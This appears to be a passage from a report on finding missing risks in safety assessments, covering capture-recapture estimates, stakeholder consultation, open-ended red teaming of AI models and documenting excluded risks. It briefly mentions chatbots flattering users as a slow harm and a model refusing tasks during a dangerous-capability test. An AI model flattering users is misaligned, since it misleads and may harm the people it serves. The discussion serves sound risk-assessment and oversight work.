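Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, tagging and releasing some animals, then counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have borrowed this technique, called capture-recapture, and it also works on risk lists if two teams search separately.

Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all hazards. Its own 15 should then be about half of the total:

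20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so about 5 are missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training are likely to break both assumptions. They find the same familiar hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. In this invented example, 20 of the 60 hazards are sudden failures covered in the engineers' training, and the other 40 are slow harms that they seldom think of.

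| | Sudden failures | Slow harms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Chance that a team lists each one | 80% | 10% | |
| Average number on each team's list | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Average number on both lists | 12.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30 hazards, half the true number. The teams would estimate that they had missed three or four hazards when they had missed 33, nearly all of them slow harms. A small estimated gap is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, though a large one is a good reason to keep searching.

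Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the technique on two companies competing for a British military contract. Both had to follow the same safety standard when analysing the hazards of equipment for a land vehicle. One independent auditor compared the companies' hazard lists halfway through the assessment, and another did so at the end without seeing the earlier results.

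| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Company 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, the companies appeared to have missed only one hazard. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the search had matured, but the number of different hazards also fell by ten. The companies may have merged entries or changed their designs, and the second auditor may have matched hazards more generously, so the greater overlap does not prove that the companies had missed fewer hazards. Both companies also used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they are likely to have missed some of the same hazards.

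The comparison was still useful. It showed that one company had left out excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, and the Ministry of Defence told the winner about some of its possible omissions. The companies gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they had both listed, but two were rated negligible by one company and catastrophic by the other. Most of the disagreements came from differences between the designs, such as one company's use of more toxic materials.

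Potts and colleagues estimated that the warfarin clinic had a total of 190 risks. The two workshops had found roughly 110 different ones, so about 80 would be missing. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. The researchers treated a partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches in full would have given an estimate of about 150, and ignoring them would have given about 260.

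An assessor who wants a reassuring figure can increase the overlap between the two teams' lists by writing broad entries. In the military project, one defence company's "human error" corresponded to three separate hazards on the other's list, including inadequate training. Letting the teams share a checklist would also increase the overlap. A regulator could prevent both by choosing the second team and matching the entries itself, but somebody would have to pay for that team. The military project had two teams only because two companies were bidding. A language model could supply a second list cheaply, but if the first team had consulted a similar model, the two lists would probably share many gaps.

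### Asking outsiders before the scope is fixed

People whose jobs and interests differ are more likely to have different blind spots. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review of where current practice falls short, describes some technical standards that broadly define the people an assessor should consider. One standard's example, on driverless cars, includes taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as passengers.

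Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for involving affected people in decisions about scope are limited or underused. They cite evidence that involving these people leads to definitions of the problem that are fairer and better suited to its context, but they consider turning discussions with them into action an open problem.

The warfarin clinic offers some evidence that a different group produces a different list. Its governance board, which included patient representatives, had discussed the suitability of the rooms and the choice of blood-testing machine. Both subjects were largely missing from the workshops. But doctors, managers and researchers also sat on the board, so nobody can tell how much the patients contributed.

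Assessors may also ignore outside advice on scope, as the Horse Hill developer did with the council's advice about emissions from burning its oil. They can consult people after settling the list, which the AI Act's recital on outside stakeholders would allow, or invite only those likely to agree. Requiring assessors to answer each suggestion in writing would make these tactics easier to detect.

Consultation is particularly weak at finding diffuse harm. A person who stands to lose €5 has little reason to spend an evening at a public meeting, even if 20 million others stand to lose the same amount. A residents' group will turn up to oppose a noisy factory, but the victims of a fraud that takes a little from each person may not know about one another. Consumer organisations and researchers can speak for these victims if the assessor invites them and gives them enough information about the product.

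### Open-ended testing

Most tests of AI models look for dangers that somebody has already named. Open-ended red teaming is meant to find the others. Testers try to make a model do harm without working from a fixed list of harms. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that both a developer's own staff and outside groups do this before release.

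An assessor of biological weapons risk might assume that a model is dangerous only if it learned the relevant science during training. A later model that can read very long documents doesn't need to have learned it, because a user can supply the papers. The developer's list would already include biological weapons, but the assessment would have missed this route to them. Testers who explored the model freely might notice it, and the developer would then have to revise its analysis.

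Campos and colleagues want outside testers to have the expertise, time and access that SaferAI rewards in its rating, and they want developers to promise not to interfere with the testers' findings or suppress them. Each condition prevents a different way of making the testing ineffective. Without the first three, for example, a company could give two chemists a weekend with a heavily restricted model and truthfully report that open-ended testing had found no new risks.

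Even under generous conditions, this kind of testing would not be a good way to find slow harms. Testers can discover in an afternoon that a chatbot flatters people, but they can't learn that quickly whether the flattery makes users lonelier over three years. Ziosi and colleagues note that many harms emerge only after companies build a model into products and large numbers of people use them. They also find that developers' frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on how people will get access to it and use it.

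HAZOP is difficult to apply to general-purpose AI models because it requires a clear statement of what the system should do. An engineer can write one for a pump but can hardly write one for a chatbot that people use for tax returns, poetry and medical advice. Ziosi and colleagues describe a possible adaptation in which assessors start from the system's characteristics, such as its abilities and knowledge, and work out how each could lead to harm.

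Records of past accidents can suggest risks to add to the list, but public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. Catalogues such as the MIT AI Risk Repository cover a wider range of risks, and Campos and colleagues recommend using them, but a long catalogue can look complete when it isn't. If every developer relied on the same one, they would all miss the same risks.

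### A record of what the assessor left out

All these searches produce candidates that the assessor may reject. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. Under a stricter rule from Campos and colleagues, AI developers may exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must document the reason. This rule would keep most disputed slow harms on the list, since scientists often disagree about them.

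In the hospital, an entry in such a record might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the risk? | Nurses lose their skill at ranking patients |
| Who raised it? | Two nurses, in interviews |
| Why did the developer leave it out? | The hospital is responsible for training |
| Has the hospital accepted responsibility? | Not yet |
| What would reopen the decision? | Nurses do worse in a yearly exercise without the software |

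The developer's reason would look complete if no one asked about responsibility. A reader can tell from the words "not yet" that neither party currently has the harm on its list.

Explaining the decision on each risk is more useful than publishing general criteria. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI companies' policies with international standards, recommends criteria for deciding which risks are in scope, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. OpenAI had already published similar criteria when it removed persuasion from its risk list, but readers still could not tell which criterion persuasion had failed. Criteria based on measurability and immediacy would also exclude many slow harms, so stating the criteria makes a list easier to criticise but not necessarily broader.

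The EPA's 2017 rule on chemical evaluations is a partial precedent for disclosing excluded risks. The agency published what it would leave out and why, so opponents could challenge the exclusions in court, with some success. But these were broad categories chosen by a public agency, and the case does not show that a private company would be as frank about the risks it rejected.

The EU's AI Office can already ask developers that signed the code of practice for information about the key decisions in their assessments. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (November 2026), Maria Federica Martino Lena proposes that the Office also publish a taxonomy of the points at which developers make judgments that science alone cannot settle, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would have to place their decisions in this taxonomy and explain the principles behind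 them, but could still decide as they liked.

One of Martino Lena's examples is a test of GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if it hadn't refused. This was a cautious choice, because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, and OpenAI disclosed it. But OpenAI didn't identify it in the report as a choice about which error to prefer. A developer makes the same kind of judgment when it decides that loneliness is not "specific to high-impact capabilities". With a common taxonomy, the Office could compare every developer's decision and question the exceptions.

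Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. These teams could read internal drafts and ask staff which risks they had considered, but checking which risks were left out would be much easier if the company had to write them down.

### Cost, lawsuits and empty reasons

Long assessments can delay useful projects, and a duty to explain every exclusion would make them longer. The MIT repository now has more than 1,500 entries. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,600 risks would take one person about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks. For comparison, each of the two defence companies spent about 350 hours on its preliminary hazard list, safety criteria and first safety case. A company that trains the most advanced models can easily spare the time, but a small one may not be able to. Most entries would need only a line, while a few disputed ones would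 need days, so a regulator could save effort by letting developers group the obvious cases.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. EPA and the Horse Hill developer both explained what they had left out, and courts then found that much of it belonged in their assessments. A written exclusion also proves that the assessor knew of the harm, and an injured person's lawyer could use it as evidence. Companies might respond by telling staff not to raise doubtful risks in writing, and keeping a record of exclusions would then make the search for risks worse.

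Saying nothing about an excluded harm is also legally risky, because a court that asks what was reasonably foreseeable can find against a company that never considered the harm. An honest assessor can use a dated reason for the exclusion as evidence of care. Lawmakers could encourage candour by stopping claimants from using a recorded exclusion as proof of fault, but this would take evidence away from people whom the company had knowingly harmed. Showing the record only to a regulator would be less drastic and would also protect trade secrets, though the public would have to trust the regulator to read it critically.

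Companies could also comply by using stock phrases such as "not sufficiently severe", which fits almost any slow harm, so readers would learn very little from it. The EU code already requires developers to justify some of their criteria, but Martino Lena points out that it lets them decide how much justification is enough. Regulators could require developers to state, for each entry, the test that the risk failed, the evidence used and the finding that would reverse the decision. If several developers gave the same reason without evidence, the AI Office could start by questioning that reason.

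Better reasons don't help if nobody acts on them. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) reports that company audits at Texas City, where a refinery exploded in 2005, had identified serious risks, but managers had not intervened. Like the Nimrod's hot duct, those risks were already in writing.
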